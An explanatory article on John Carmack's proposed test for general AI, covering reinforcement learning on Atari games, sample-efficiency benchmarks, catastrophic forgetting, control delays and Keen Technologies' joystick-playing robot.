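# John Carmack's test for general AI: learning games and tasks from raw experience

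## What Carmack asks of a general AI

John Carmack is an American programmer who co-founded id Software, led the programming of the video games *Doom* and *Quake*, and later built rockets and virtual-reality headsets. Since 2022 he has run Keen Technologies, a small research company in Dallas that works on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to learn any intellectual task that a person can. Carmack thinks such a machine would demonstrate its general intelligence by learning unfamiliar games and tasks from its own experience, as people and animals do, without relying on a huge dataset.

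He made this demand most concretely in May 2025, in a talk at Upper Bound, the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute's (Amii) yearly conference in Edmonton. Carmack's *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025) propose a "reality check" for people who believe that AGI in a robot body is close, which is to tell a humanoid robot that dances well to pick up a joystick and learn an obscure video game. Engineers can prepare a dance in advance, but not a game they didn't know the robot would face. A student who has never seen the game can pick it up in about an hour. According to Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025), the page that accompanies the video of the talk, Carmack's wider complaint was that AI research had grown too comfortable in "turn-based" simulations. He brought a robot that plays a real Atari console.

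Carmack has published no formal definition of AGI with a pass mark. The joystick remark doesn't specify how obscure the game must be, how long the robot may practise or what score would count. The same notes sketch a benchmark with a rotating set of games, but only in a few lines. "Carmack's test" is therefore a reconstruction from his interviews, his talk and Keen's research. Other people's tests are hardly more settled. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compares that model with the tests researchers have proposed, notes that neither man specified a definition or a threshold and that no empirical test is generally accepted.

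### Learning from play and learning from text

Carmack has in mind reinforcement learning, in which an agent, a system that observes, acts and learns, finds out by trial and error which actions bring more reward. In the old Atari game Breakout, for example, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The agent receives 60 images of the screen, or frames, every second, each a grid of 160 by 210 coloured dots. Nobody tells it which dots are the ball. It responds with a joystick action, such as left, right or a press of the button. When the ball breaks a brick, the score goes up, and that increase is the reward.

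The difficulty is that the reward comes late. The movement that saved the ball happened many frames before the brick broke, and the agent has to work out which of its actions deserves the credit. A common method, Q-learning, has the agent keep an estimate Q(s, a) of all the future reward it can expect if it takes action a when the screen shows s. Suppose it acts, collects a reward r and sees a new screen s′. It then shifts its old estimate a little towards

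r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

that is, the reward it just got plus the value of the best action a′ now open to it. The factor γ is slightly below 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a brick that breaks a hundred steps from now is worth about 37% of one that breaks at once. Over thousands of such corrections the value of a broken brick spreads backwards to the paddle movements that led to it. A neural network computes the estimates, so that what the agent learns on one screen carries over to similar ones.

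The agent must also try actions whose value it does not know yet, which can lower its score. Carmack reports in his notes that an agent that acts at random one time in ten scores much worse than one that does so one time in a hundred. In Breakout, a single step the wrong way under a fast ball often loses a life.

In 2013 the AI company DeepMind showed that a program could learn Atari games like this from the screen image alone. The result impressed Carmack, who knew from his work that cheating programs had long played computer games at superhuman level, but did so by reading the game's internal data. He had once said that anyone who managed to write one that worked from the pixels deserved to win. But he also noted that researchers usually let their agents play 200 million frames of a game, which takes 38 days without a break at 60 frames a second. That is poor compared with the student's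 hour, though he allowed that it would be rather impressive for a newborn baby to master a video game in its first weeks.

The agent's stream of experience is a single ordered sequence of observations, actions and rewards, and each action partly determines what the agent observes next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of making a language model such as those behind ChatGPT, the training program instead draws passages in random order from an enormous body of text. The network predicts how each passage continues, and the program adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, to make the next prediction better. The network takes no actions, and its predictions don't affect which passage comes next. Carmack calls this the "throw-everything-in-a-blender approach". People have to learn from their experiences in the order they happen, but he suspects that the network needs the random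 order because it would forget each book as it learned the next if it were trained on the same text one book at a time.

This contrast explains Carmack's remark that a language model can "know everything without learning anything". A model can recite the rules of a thousand games because people wrote those rules down and the model was trained on the text. That does not mean it could play a game nobody has described and get better at it. Carmack still finds what the models have accomplished "awe inspiring", and he admits he is somewhat worried that they might turn out to learn in unfamiliar environments after all.

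### A year of life and a toddler

Carmack announced in a 2019 post that he would work on AGI. In 2022, at a public conversation about his new company, he argued that a machine with the right algorithm should not need all the data on the internet. He said that a year of life is a billion frames at 30 frames per second and fits on a thumb drive, yet a one-year-old is clearly intelligent.

The frame count is roughly right. Thirty frames a second for 31,536,000 seconds makes about 946 million frames, or perhaps half that excluding an infant's sleep. The claim that the video would fit on a thumb drive is harder to accept. A one-terabyte drive holds about a kilobyte per frame, which gives the quality of a poor video call, and the estimate ignores sound and touch. Still, needing a few more terabytes would not undermine the argument. The argument is weaker where it assumes that the child has only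 the year of video to learn from.

In a five-hour interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast in August 2022, Carmack described the milestone he was waiting for as a system like a "learning disabled toddler", a child with special needs who can still enjoy a favourite television programme and video game, and whom people can teach in a recognisably human way. He thought that the rest would then be "a done deal". Engineers and developmental psychologists could restore the system to an earlier state after a failed lesson, or teach two copies differently and keep the better method. He also wanted to postpone the debate about safety and ethics until such a system existed. He did not expect a sudden leap, because the first such systems would need thousands of processors and data centres take years to build.

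He told Fridman that none of the AI systems of the time came close to this. They turned inputs into outputs, and none was a "being" going through a lifelong process of learning. He pointed to Gato, a 2022 DeepMind model that could play many Atari games and do other tasks. Gato had learned to play from records of other agents, each of which had followed a reward that people had programmed for the game, and it had no motivation of its own to play.

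In an early 2023 interview, Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, Carmack repeats the milestone in milder words: the equivalent of a toddler that "can't even do multiplication" but that people can interact with and teach. In the same interview he also sets a bar that such a toddler would be unlikely to meet: the first "signs of life" of AGI would be a being on a computer that most people recognise as intelligent, conscious and roughly on a human level. In 2025 he used a lower standard, observing that no system could reproduce fundamental things that cats and dogs do. The joystick task does not require judges to decide whether a system is conscious, a subject Carmack has little patience with.

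Carmack has been more consistent about the kind of setting a general AI needs. In 2022 he said that it needs no physical body, and that he would almost dismiss any group that made one central to its approach. He did want it to run in real time, at around 30 frames a second, so that it could interact with people. Keen's later Atari robot fits the real-time requirement more obviously than it fits his view that a body is unnecessary.

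Carmack made his forecasts in the same years. He told Fridman that around 2020 he had put the chance of signs of life by 2030, from any laboratory, at 50%, and had since raised it to 55 or 60%. He told Dallas Innovates about 60% for 2030 and 95% for 2050. In September 2023, according to TechSpot's *John Carmack foresees a breakthrough in artificial general intelligence by 2030*, he said that nobody yet had "line of sight on a solution" but that not much seemed left to do. Some headlines overstated his forecasts. TweakTown's *John Carmack reckons we'll see an artificial general intelligence fully realized* put fully realized general AI in 2030, but Carmack had given somewhat better than even odds of only signs of life by then. He gave all these figures before most of today's language models existed, and his 2025 notes contain neither odds nor a date.

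### Why he expects a short program

Carmack bases his forecasts on an argument from biology. People and animals learn a great deal from little data, so efficient learning is possible. The instructions for building a learner must be in the genome, and the genome is small. Carmack told Dallas Innovates that human DNA holds less than a gigabyte of information, and that the brain's share is around 40 megabytes, which isn't even efficiently coded. He concludes that the source code of a general AI will run to a few tens of thousands of lines, compared with 20 to 30 million for a web browser, and that one person could write it. He thinks that fewer than six key insights are missing, that each would fit on the back of an envelope, and that some may already be in overlooked papers from the 1970s, 80s or 90s.

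The program would still need to run at a large scale. Carmack compares the brain's connections, which number up to 100 trillion, with the roughly 160 billion parameters he attributes to the language model GPT-3, and puts the gap at about 500 times. He thinks the true gap is much smaller, because brains are slow and sloppy. Either way, he expects suitable hardware to be commonly available within a decade, so the remaining task is to find the algorithm.

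The obvious objection is that a child does not start from nothing, but from hundreds of millions of years of evolution, which one might call a form of pretraining. The size of the genome is a good answer to one version of this objection, because DNA cannot contain anything like a training corpus. *AI Learning Efficiency*, a page from the computer science department of Wellesley College, puts the whole genome at about 700 megabytes, while even a "small" language model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, needs some 12 gigabytes to store its parameters. Genes also do not vary with the language a child will speak.

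The 40 megabytes that Carmack allows for the brain could also hold reflexes, the layout of the visual system, an interest in faces and a timetable of when to learn what. Any of these could greatly reduce the experience a child needs. Carmack accepts part of this. He told Fridman that something fundamental has to produce curiosity and goals, though he had no firm view of what it was and doubted that it was among the half-dozen missing insights. His own figures also leave a gap, since 50,000 lines of code at 40 characters each make 2 megabytes, a twentieth of what he allows for the brain. Inefficient coding may account for the difference, or the difference may be the innate preparation that he leaves out.

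A short program can also be very hard to find, just as a twenty-character password is short but hard to guess. The genome estimate limits how much code someone would have to type, but it is little help in predicting how long the search will take. It is therefore much stronger evidence for Carmack's belief that one person could write the code than for the 2030 date.

Carmack himself supplied the main rival view when he told Fridman, in discussing self-driving cars, that with enough data everything becomes a matter of filling in between known examples. If so, a large enough dataset would leave very little in the world unfamiliar, and the missing algorithm would matter less. The word "obscure" in the joystick challenge is therefore important, because the two views lead to different predictions only for a game that the dataset does not cover.

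### Keen Technologies

If the program is short, a small team might find it, and Keen is a bet on that. Carmack got into the field after OpenAI's founders tried to recruit him and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, gave him a reading list of about 40 papers. He founded Keen in 2022 and raised $20 million that August. Amii's *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023) lists the investors Nat Friedman and Sequoia Capital among the leaders of the round. In December he left his consulting post at Meta to work on Keen full-time. He told Dallas Innovates that Keen had "zero near-term business opportunities". He put his chance of solving the problem at perhaps a couple of percent, but with trillions at stake he thought it a fair bet for someone who could afford to lose. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning whose textbook Carmack had read twice, joined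 in September 2023, and they aimed for a "genuine AI prototype by 2030". Taproot Edmonton's *Tech pioneers partner to create artificial general intelligence by 2030* (2023) quotes an admission from the launch that the team's size was the "elephant in the room", when rivals had thousands of technical staff. Keen had six researchers by May 2025 and sells no product. Sutton left in July 2026 to found his own laboratory, according to The Next Web's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026).

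## Setting the test: games, experience and scoring

### Why old Atari games

Carmack does most of his research on games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, mainly because nobody made them with AI research in mind. He argues in the *UpperBound 25 talk notes* that a researcher who builds an environment to test a pet idea will inevitably make it easier for the idea to look good. The Atari mazes, shooters and ball games also cause different problems for learning programs. An agent may stall at one point in Qbert and start losing ground at another in Atlantis, which gives the researcher a specific failure to explain.

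Carmack began with the Sega Master System, a later console than the Atari, partly to be contrary. He switched to Atari so he could compare his experiments with the large body of published work on it. Most of that work uses the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), the standard software for running Atari games as tasks for learning agents. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026), Keen's paper on its robot, gives the same reason for choosing ALE games: researchers already know how well the usual algorithms do on them.

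Carmack chooses simple games over ones like Minecraft and Pokémon. He agrees that scrolling and 3D games will bring new challenges, but he thinks the simple ones still pose unsolved problems that extra complication won't help to solve. Complicated games also tempt researchers to read the game's internal data instead of the screen, which he regards as cheating.

### Two hours of play

High scores on these games no longer impress Carmack much. Agents now match or beat the best reported human scores on most of them after learning from hundreds of millions of frames, which amounts to weeks of nonstop play. He is more interested in how much an agent learns from a small amount of play.

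The usual measure of this is Atari 100k, a benchmark from 2020 that covers 26 games. An agent gets 100,000 steps in each game. At every step it picks an action, which the software repeats for four frames, so the allowance is 400,000 frames, or 111 minutes. The professional tester who set the human scores had about two hours of practice. Researchers put all the games on one scale with the formula

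(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score),

which gives 0 for random play and 1 for the tester. They then usually report the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of all runs, so that a few very easy games do not dominate the average.

In *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023), Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues passed 1.0 on this measure with an agent called BBF. BBF uses a form of Q-learning and stores its past experience in a replay buffer, which it keeps learning from. It makes eight learning updates for every step of play, whereas DQN, DeepMind's early Atari agent, makes one update every four steps. A network trained so often on so little experience tends to fit its earliest games too closely. To counter this, BBF resets the last layers of its network to random values at regular intervals, moves the earlier layers halfway towards random values,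 and relearns from the buffer. It also practises predicting its own internal description of future screens, so it can keep learning even when it scores no points. A run takes about ten hours on half of a data-centre graphics processor.

BBF can average above 1.0 without playing every game as well as the tester. Schwarzer and colleagues point out that no agent had reached human level on all 26 games without far more than two hours of data. Carmack objects that Atari 100k does not use sticky actions, where the software ignores the agent's choice one time in four and repeats its previous action. Without them, a game that starts in the same state and receives the same actions always plays out identically, so an agent can succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. When Schwarzer and colleagues switched sticky actions on, BBF's scores hardly fell. They also tried BBF on 29 Atari games outside the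 benchmark, which were considerably harder. On these, it roughly matched DQN, which had trained on 500 times as much data. That is fairly good evidence that BBF's designers had not just tuned it to the 26 benchmark games.

Progress since then has been slow by this measure. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, report an interquartile mean of 1.070 against BBF's 1.045. Their agent beats the human tester on 14 of the 26 games, compared with 12 for BBF, but BBF has the higher plain average, 2.247 against 1.799. Their comparison leaves out EfficientZero V2, an agent that plans ahead with a learned model of the game. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) names that agent as the best on the benchmark. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient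 Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, average the estimates of five BBF networks and raise the score from 0.84 to 0.96, using about eight times the computing. Both scores are low because they allowed only two updates per step. When they enlarged a single BBF network to about the same total size, its score fell to 0.72. BBF is therefore still a reasonable baseline after three years.

Agents allowed more practice have gone much further. *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, September 2026) describes an agent that learned Craftax, a dungeon game with 67 achievements, from scratch. The game is hard because early choices, such as gathering material for armour, bring benefits much later, and an episode can last 100,000 steps. A randomly initialised network managed only 14 of the achievements in a thousand episodes. The trained agent makes armour, casts fireballs and fights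 its way down to the sixth dungeon level, earning 71% of the maximum reward. Its training took 20 billion steps, 200,000 times the Atari 100k allowance, which would take about 42 years to play at an Atari agent's usual 15 decisions a second.

### The draft benchmark

Atari 100k also lets an agent start each game with a fresh network and forget that game afterwards. Carmack wants one agent to play several games in turn, return to earlier ones, and still play them well. The slides of his 2025 talk, Keen Technologies' *Research Directions*, contain a draft of such a benchmark, with question marks after many of the details.

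| Design choice | Draft | On the slide |
|---|---|---|
| Games | Eight | Question |
| Order | Three cycles through all the games | Question |
| Experience | 400,000 frames per game in each cycle | Question |
| Change of game | At any moment, or only when a game ends | Question |
| Control delay and real-time play | Perhaps | Question |
| Score | Sum over the last cycle, no separate evaluation | Stated |
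| Actions | Full set, with sticky actions | Stated |
| Baseline | BBF learning from scratch | Stated |

The slide's "400k frames per cycle" seems to mean 400,000 frames for each of the eight games, though it could also mean 50,000 each. Carmack adds that the total comes close to the computing needed for the 26 games of Atari 100k, which is true only with the larger number. Three cycles of eight games would then make 9.6 million frames, or about 44 hours of play, compared with 10.4 million frames, or about 48 hours, for Atari 100k. An agent would play a game for 111 minutes, spend 13 hours on the other seven, and then return to it. Only the last cycle counts, and it would take just under 15 hours.

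In his slides on learning tasks in sequence, Carmack also says that the agent should get no label identifying the current game. He calls such a label cheating, because he sees no real difference between reaching a new level and switching to a new game. With a label, a designer could give each game its own network. He also rules out schedules timed to game changes, such as making the agent explore more whenever a new game begins. Using the full action set removes a smaller hint, since researchers often offer an agent only those of ALE's 18 joystick actions that do something in the current game.

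Switching games in mid-play causes a problem for Q-learning. When a game ends, no future reward remains, so the agent corrects its estimate towards the last reward alone. If the agent treats a switch as an ending, it learns that a safe screen leads to death, and Carmack says it will "hallucinate a reason". One remedy is a separate signal that play has stopped but the player has not lost. Waiting for the game to end would avoid the problem, but a full game of Pitfall! lasts 20 minutes, so the agent would get more time on some games than on others.

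The scoring also needs more work than the slide suggests. A sum of raw points would mostly depend on the games whose scores run into the millions, so the benchmark would need something like the human-normalised scale. It would also have to score BBF while it learns, like the other agents, because BBF's published results come from the end of training. The benchmark must also set how long BBF may practise. If a fresh BBF gets 400,000 frames of each game, the competing agent will have had three times as many frames of each by the end, and could win even with a rather poor memory. Eight separate copies of BBF with 1.2 million frames each would be a much tougher baseline, since BBF keeps improving with more play.

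Keen has since released the code and building instructions for its Atari robot, but the robot is a separate project from the eight-game benchmark. The draft doesn't name the benchmark's eight games. The talk notes list eight games for the robot, but Keen chose those partly because they restart at the press of the joystick button.

### Forgetting the old game

The benchmark is meant to expose two failures. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill when it learns a new one. Carmack reports that when a current agent returns to a game after learning others, it starts out playing almost at random. It relearns the game faster than it first learned it, but he still finds this unacceptable, since people retain much of a skill they haven't used for years.

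The cause is that a network uses the same weights for everything. In the simplest case, the estimated value of a screen s is a weighted sum of the features that the network detects on it, Q(s) = w · φ(s). If the estimate is wrong by δ, a learning update with step size α changes the weights by α δ φ(s). The estimate for any other screen u then changes too, by

α δ φ(s) · φ(u),

and, barring coincidence, this is zero only if the two screens share no features. A correction for a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man may therefore alter the value of a paddle position in Breakout. Deep networks have the same problem in every layer.

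Carmack argues that even if such side effects were random, they would become destructive over enough updates instead of cancelling out. At BBF's rate, an agent would make 5.6 million updates between two visits to the same game. If each update nudged a weight randomly by the same amount, the weight would typically end up about 2,400 nudges from where it began, since the distance grows with the square root of the number of nudges. Real updates are worse than random ones because they all push the weights towards whatever helps in the current game.

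A network that forgets earlier games may still be large enough to hold several. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports a single model that learned the Atari 100k games and reached 110.4% of the human score. But it trained on the games in parallel, so updates for one game constantly alternated with updates for the others. Carmack considers learning games one after another much harder.

### Starting each game as a beginner

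The other failure concerns transfer, the ability to learn a new task faster because of earlier ones. Someone who has played a dozen arcade games knows that things moving towards you are usually dangerous. Carmack accepts that an agent which has just "opened its eyes" will play like an idiot, but he thinks it shouldn't still do so when it starts a new game after weeks of mastering others.

Carmack has not been encouraged by past attempts to show transfer. In a contest called Gotta Learn Fast, OpenAI invited researchers to build agents that would use their experience of some levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog* to learn others quickly. According to Carmack, the winners learned from scratch, because the million steps they had were plenty. His draft benchmark allows a tenth of that per visit, which makes earlier experience more valuable. He also cites DeepMind's Gato as a case of negative transfer,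 because after learning many games together it learned a new one less well than an untrained network did. He connects this with "loss of plasticity", the tendency of a network to become worse at learning the longer it trains. Chen and colleagues found that a few weights in a layer of their Atari agents grow far larger than the rest, especially when the agent reuses its data heavily, which may be a symptom of this loss. Their remedy is to reset the layer, but this can also destroy something useful.

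Without changes, BBF would struggle in Carmack's benchmark, partly because of its resets. BBF can erase much of its network and recover because its buffer holds all its experience of the one game it is learning. In a sequence of games, it would also have to keep its experience of earlier games in the buffer and relearn them all after each reset.

As Carmack intends, the total score for the last cycle rewards fast learning, good memory and transfer together, but it doesn't show which of them an agent lacks. By the last cycle, the agent has already played every game twice, so it could do well by remembering the games without transferring anything between them. Scores from the earlier cycles could help distinguish these abilities. If an agent learns its eighth game faster than a fresh copy of itself would, it has transferred something, and its scores in the first few minutes each time it returns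 to a game would show how much it had forgotten.

### Fewer rewards, and a choice of games

Carmack suspects that Atari games also award points too often. People seldom watch the score as they play, and in Yars' Revenge they can see it only between levels. Most useful work consists of a long series of actions with a reward at the end. One could make any game harder by withholding the agent's points until it loses a life or the game ends.

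In Montezuma's Revenge, the first points come from a key in the starting room. Reaching it takes a long, precise sequence of moves that an agent acting at random rarely finds. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) addresses this with Wayfarer, an agent that invents its own goals. Wayfarer learns which screens lie close together in time and uses this to practise skills that last many steps, such as crossing a room, without needing points from the game. It has the best results on ten of the hardest Atari games among agents that learn from a single stream of experience, but it still plays 200 million frames of each. Carmack's 2025 remark that agents were "orders of magnitude" away from human efficiency on such games remains fair.

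He has also imagined leaving the agent alone with a library of games, where it would play one until it got bored and then switch to another. It could earn a reward for each new top-ten score, in proportion to how much the score raised its human-normalised average. The rewards would shrink once it was far better than people. Carmack hasn't decided whether the agent may quit in the middle of a game. Because it would choose how to divide its time, one could no longer compare it with BBF game by game.

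### Whether to keep the past

The obvious way to guard against forgetting is to keep old experience and continue practising on it. A lecture from the University of Alberta traces this idea to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut used "rehearsing" to "deblur old memories" in a network. Carmack thinks it is practical to keep a perfect memory of an agent's whole history, since terabytes of storage are cheap. At one byte per pixel, all 9.6 million frames of his own benchmark would take up about 320 gigabytes before compression.

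Carmack doubts, however, that storage alone will be enough. While playing, an agent can discover that it has overrated a move by trying it and not getting the expected reward, but it can't do this when it only studies old records. Q-learning makes the problem worse because it always builds on the highest of several uncertain estimates, which is often the one with the largest error. The agent can end up with what he calls "a coherent fantasy untested by reality". In the draft benchmark, this could continue for 13 hours before the agent saw a game again.

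Two of Carmack's colleagues at Keen, Richard Sutton and Joseph Modayil, preferred to do without a replay buffer. In "streaming" reinforcement learning, the agent learns from each moment once, as it happens, and then discards it. This takes far less memory and computing, and Carmack concedes that brains do not keep raw recordings either. But deep networks have tended to become unstable when they learn this way. At the conference where Carmack spoke, the Alberta researcher Rupam Mahmood presented new optimisers and normalisation methods that overcome this "stream barrier", according to Amii's *Rupam Mahmood, Streaming Deep RL, Upper Bound 2025* (2025). Carmack was sceptical that a streaming agent could learn diverse tasks over days of training. Although Sutton and Modayil co-wrote the paper, Keen's robot uses a replay buffer. Its agent does reserve part of every batch for its newest experience.

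On 13 July 2026 Sutton and Khurram Javed, who designed the robot, announced that they were leaving Keen to found Oak Lab. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* quotes Sutton calling the new venture "a slightly different path toward understanding intelligence". He praised Carmack and Keen, but called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they need "fundamentally new ideas". Oak Lab's methods do not store or replay data. Its long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns in real time on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

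Its first research post is about how a network assigns blame for an error. Standard methods adjust all the weights, including those that only respond to noise. Sutton and Javed's algorithm, NetworkIDBD, learns which signals predict something and gives credit only to those. Sutton had already proposed something similar for a whole agent in 2025. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes this proposal, in which every weight has its own learned step size. In the formula above, this would replace the single α with a separate one for each weight. An agent could then protect the weights that an old game depends on while changing others, if it could tell them apart.

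In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast interview by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. The algorithm keeps replacing a few little-used units of a network with new ones. This helps the network keep learning, but a network that learns well can still forget. Sutton and Javed, the founders of Oak Lab, also argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent can never finish learning about it and must keep correcting itself. Carmack could agree with most of this. He doubted whether an agent with no record of its past could stay good at several different games for days. Oak Lab's first published tests, which involve picking out a real pattern from noise, do not address that doubt.

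## Running the test in real time on a robot

### A world that does not wait

Researchers usually run Atari games in turns. The game pauses until the agent has chosen an action, then carries it out at once and shows the result. Carmack objected to this at Upper Bound, writing in his *UpperBound 25 talk notes* that "Reality is not a turn based game." He illustrated the difference with pictures of a Go board and a football match, where the ball keeps moving while a player thinks.

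Learning programs normally call the game whenever they are ready for another step. Carmack asks researchers to reverse this, so that the game runs on its own clock and calls the agent. The same code can then run with a simulated game or a real console, since neither waits for the agent.

He also wants the agent to learn from one game at a time. Many agents train on many copies of a game at once, which is easier because each learning update draws on more varied situations. Slides by Keen Technologies call these parallel games "a crutch". Carmack expects that training an AGI will need them for speed, but he thinks something is wrong with an algorithm that can't learn from a single game, since animals learn from one life each.

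In real time, an agent can act only as often as its network can compute an answer. Carmack reports that good versions of the older algorithms make 15 decisions a second on consumer hardware, while some of the newer, data-efficient ones are orders of magnitude too slow. BBF takes ten hours to get through less than two hours of play, which is less than a fifth of the necessary speed. Delays in cameras, screens and motors would remain even if faster processors solved this problem, so the test doesn't penalise an agent only for slow hardware.

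### What a delay does to a learning agent

Carmack encourages people to try an online reaction test, where they will average over 160 milliseconds. An Atari game advances about ten frames in that time, so an agent with similar latency has to choose its action for a screen it has not seen yet.

The cost depends on how predictable the game is. Derman, Dalal and Mannor (2021), in *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies*, work through a tiny example with two states. The agent earns one point per step if its action matches the current state, and nothing otherwise. Whatever it does, the world switches to the other state with probability p, which is at least one half. If actions take effect m steps late, the best fixed rule earns an average of

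(1 + (2p − 1)^m) / 2

points per step. When the world always switches (p = 1), the agent can work out which state is coming and the delay costs nothing. When p is 0.9, a delay of five steps reduces the average from 1 to 0.66. Ten steps reduce it to 0.55, hardly better than guessing.

Carmack says classic value-learning agents cope fairly well with added delay. As the delay grows, their scores fall quickly in Breakout and more slowly in Ms. Pac-Man, but they still learn. Q-learning already has to deal with rewards that come many frames late, so a few more frames make little difference.

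With a control delay, agents that predict the result of each action do much worse. Suppose an agent has been pushing the joystick right and now pushes left. For the next few frames the paddle continues to the right, because the earlier commands are still taking effect. The agent's model therefore learns from an example in which "left" moved the paddle right. After enough of these examples, it will learn that the joystick has an odd effect or none. The Keen Technologies slides list BBF's self-prediction technique among the methods that suffer. If Carmack adds a control delay to his draft benchmark, his own baseline will have this problem too.

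Valensi, Derman and colleagues tested the planning agent EfficientZero on 15 Atari games in *Tree Search-Based Policy Optimization under Stochastic Execution Delay* (2024). When each action took effect after a constant delay of five steps, about a third of a second, the unmodified agent averaged 323 points in Qbert and 348 in Asterix. They then had the agent use its model to predict the screen after its pending actions took effect, and choose its next action for that screen. This version averaged 13,086 points in Qbert and 10,758 in Asterix.

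The evidence that value-learning agents decline gently is weaker. In *At Human Speed*, Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018) trained IMPALA, an agent without a model of the game, for 200 million frames on each of six Atari games. Adding delays of up to a third of a second lowered its scores significantly on five of them. Results were mixed on the sixth, Ms. Pac-Man, where Carmack also saw a slow decline. IMPALA received a list of the actions that had yet to take effect, so in principle it had all the information it needed. The trouble is that with 18 joystick actions and a delay of five steps, about 1.9 million different lists can accompany every screen.

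Firoiu and colleagues compare prediction to human eyesight. People see a moving object slightly ahead of its last registered position, which helps them return a tennis serve despite their slow reactions. In the fighting game *Super Smash Bros. Melee*, an agent with a predictive model and a 200-millisecond delay won three of eight games against the top player in the UK. An agent with the same delay but no predictive model lost all six of its games.

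The quick fix is to program the delay into the agent's model, so that it pairs each change on the screen with the action that caused it. Carmack expects this to recover much of the lost performance, but he calls it "avoiding the problem to be addressed". An engineer has to measure the delay for the agent, and the fix fails when the delay changes. Valensi and colleagues' agent handled delays that vary at random, but the software gave it the current delay at every step, whereas a person using a sluggish joystick has to discover the delay by playing.

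### The 2025 demonstration

The robot Carmack brought to Upper Bound played an Atari 2600+, a modern version of the old console. A camera filmed the screen, three servo motors moved the joystick, and a gaming laptop ran the learning software during play. The slides call the project "kind of a stunt", but it was also a way to find out what else simulations leave out.

When the robot moves the joystick from one position to another, the stick passes through positions that the agent did not choose. In Atlantis, the direction of the stick decides which gun fires, so the robot could fire the wrong one. Carmack concluded that an agent may need to observe its own last action as well as the screen, which most Atari agents don't do.

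Carmack was surprised that the hardest part was reading the score, which the agent needs as its reward. Computers have recognised digits for decades, but each game shows its score differently. Yars' Revenge hides it most of the time and Berzerk moves it around, so the team dropped both games. Keen had several score-reading programs by the time of the talk, but the team still worried that they would malfunction during it. The servos and joysticks also kept wearing out. According to the slides, which include no scores, the agent nevertheless learned decently within a few hours, and human-level performance is feasible, especially with a large remote processor.

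### The Robotroller and the Devbox

Keen then developed the demonstration into Physical Atari, a kit that other researchers can build. Javed and colleagues described it in a paper for the Reinforcement Learning Conference in Montréal in August 2026.

The Robotroller uses two servos to tilt an unmodified Atari joystick and a third to press its button. A consumer 3D printer can make the custom parts in about 12 hours, and the remaining parts cost around $400. Javed and colleagues say the whole kit costs under $1,000, though this probably excludes the desktop computer that runs the agent.

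Most of the engineering went into making the robot last. Screws came loose, plastic gears wore down, and eventually the joystick wore out, because the robot jerked it more roughly than people do. The team switched to metal parts and smoother movements, and added a safeguard, which they call a high-current reflex. If a motor draws more than 1.2 amperes, which usually means it is stuck or pushing against something, the software makes it hold its position and cuts its power for a millisecond. After these changes, the same joystick lasted through weeks of continuous play.

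The Devbox, a small computer with a five-inch screen, replaces the console. It runs the Arcade Learning Environment at 60 frames a second and reads the joystick's wires. It also displays AprilTags, square black-and-white markers similar to QR codes, around the game. Four of them mark the corners, so the agent's software can find the game in the camera image. A fifth shows whether the latest reward was 1, 0 or −1, so the software doesn't have to read the score from the game, a problem the team has not solved. A sixth changes with every new reward, so the software doesn't mistake two rewards in quick succession for one.

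To measure the latency, the team had the Devbox display a tag that commanded a joystick movement, and timed how long the robot took to complete it. Most movements took about 165 milliseconds, close to human reaction time. This figure includes the delays from the screen, camera, image processing and motors, but not the time the neural network takes to pick an action.

### Perceive, act, then learn

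The agent runs a loop 30 times a second. It takes the newest camera image, crops it to the game, reads the reward from the tags and sends its action to the motors. It then learns in the time left before the next image, because learning first would add computing time to the latency. The agent picks a new action on every second image, or 15 times a second, and makes a learning update on every fourth.

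Each update uses the four most recent moments of experience and twelve chosen at random from the replay buffer. A full run of 600,000 images includes 150,000 updates. BBF makes 800,000 updates from a third as much play, so an agent may have to give up a lot of learning to keep pace with a real game.

The agent learns values much as in Q-learning, but it corrects its estimate towards the next twelve rewards instead of only the next one:

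r₁ + γ r₂ + … + γ¹¹ r₁₂ + γ¹² Q,

where Q is the estimated value of the situation after those twelve images. Twelve images span 0.4 seconds, more than twice the robot's response time. By then the action has had time to show up on the screen, so the estimate Q can take its effect into account.

The network receives a running average of the agent's recent actions along with the image. In principle, it can learn from this how long its commands take to work, so nobody has to program that in. This is closer to the robust solution Carmack wants than a matching delay would be. But Javed and colleagues do not report how the agent performs without this input, so it is unclear how much it helps.

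### Six games, learned separately

In their first experiment, Javed and colleagues had agents learn Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo in runs of five and a half hours. They ran each game four or five times with the same settings, about 145 hours in total. The agents improved at all six games, with similar results from one run to the next, and nobody had to fix or restart anything.

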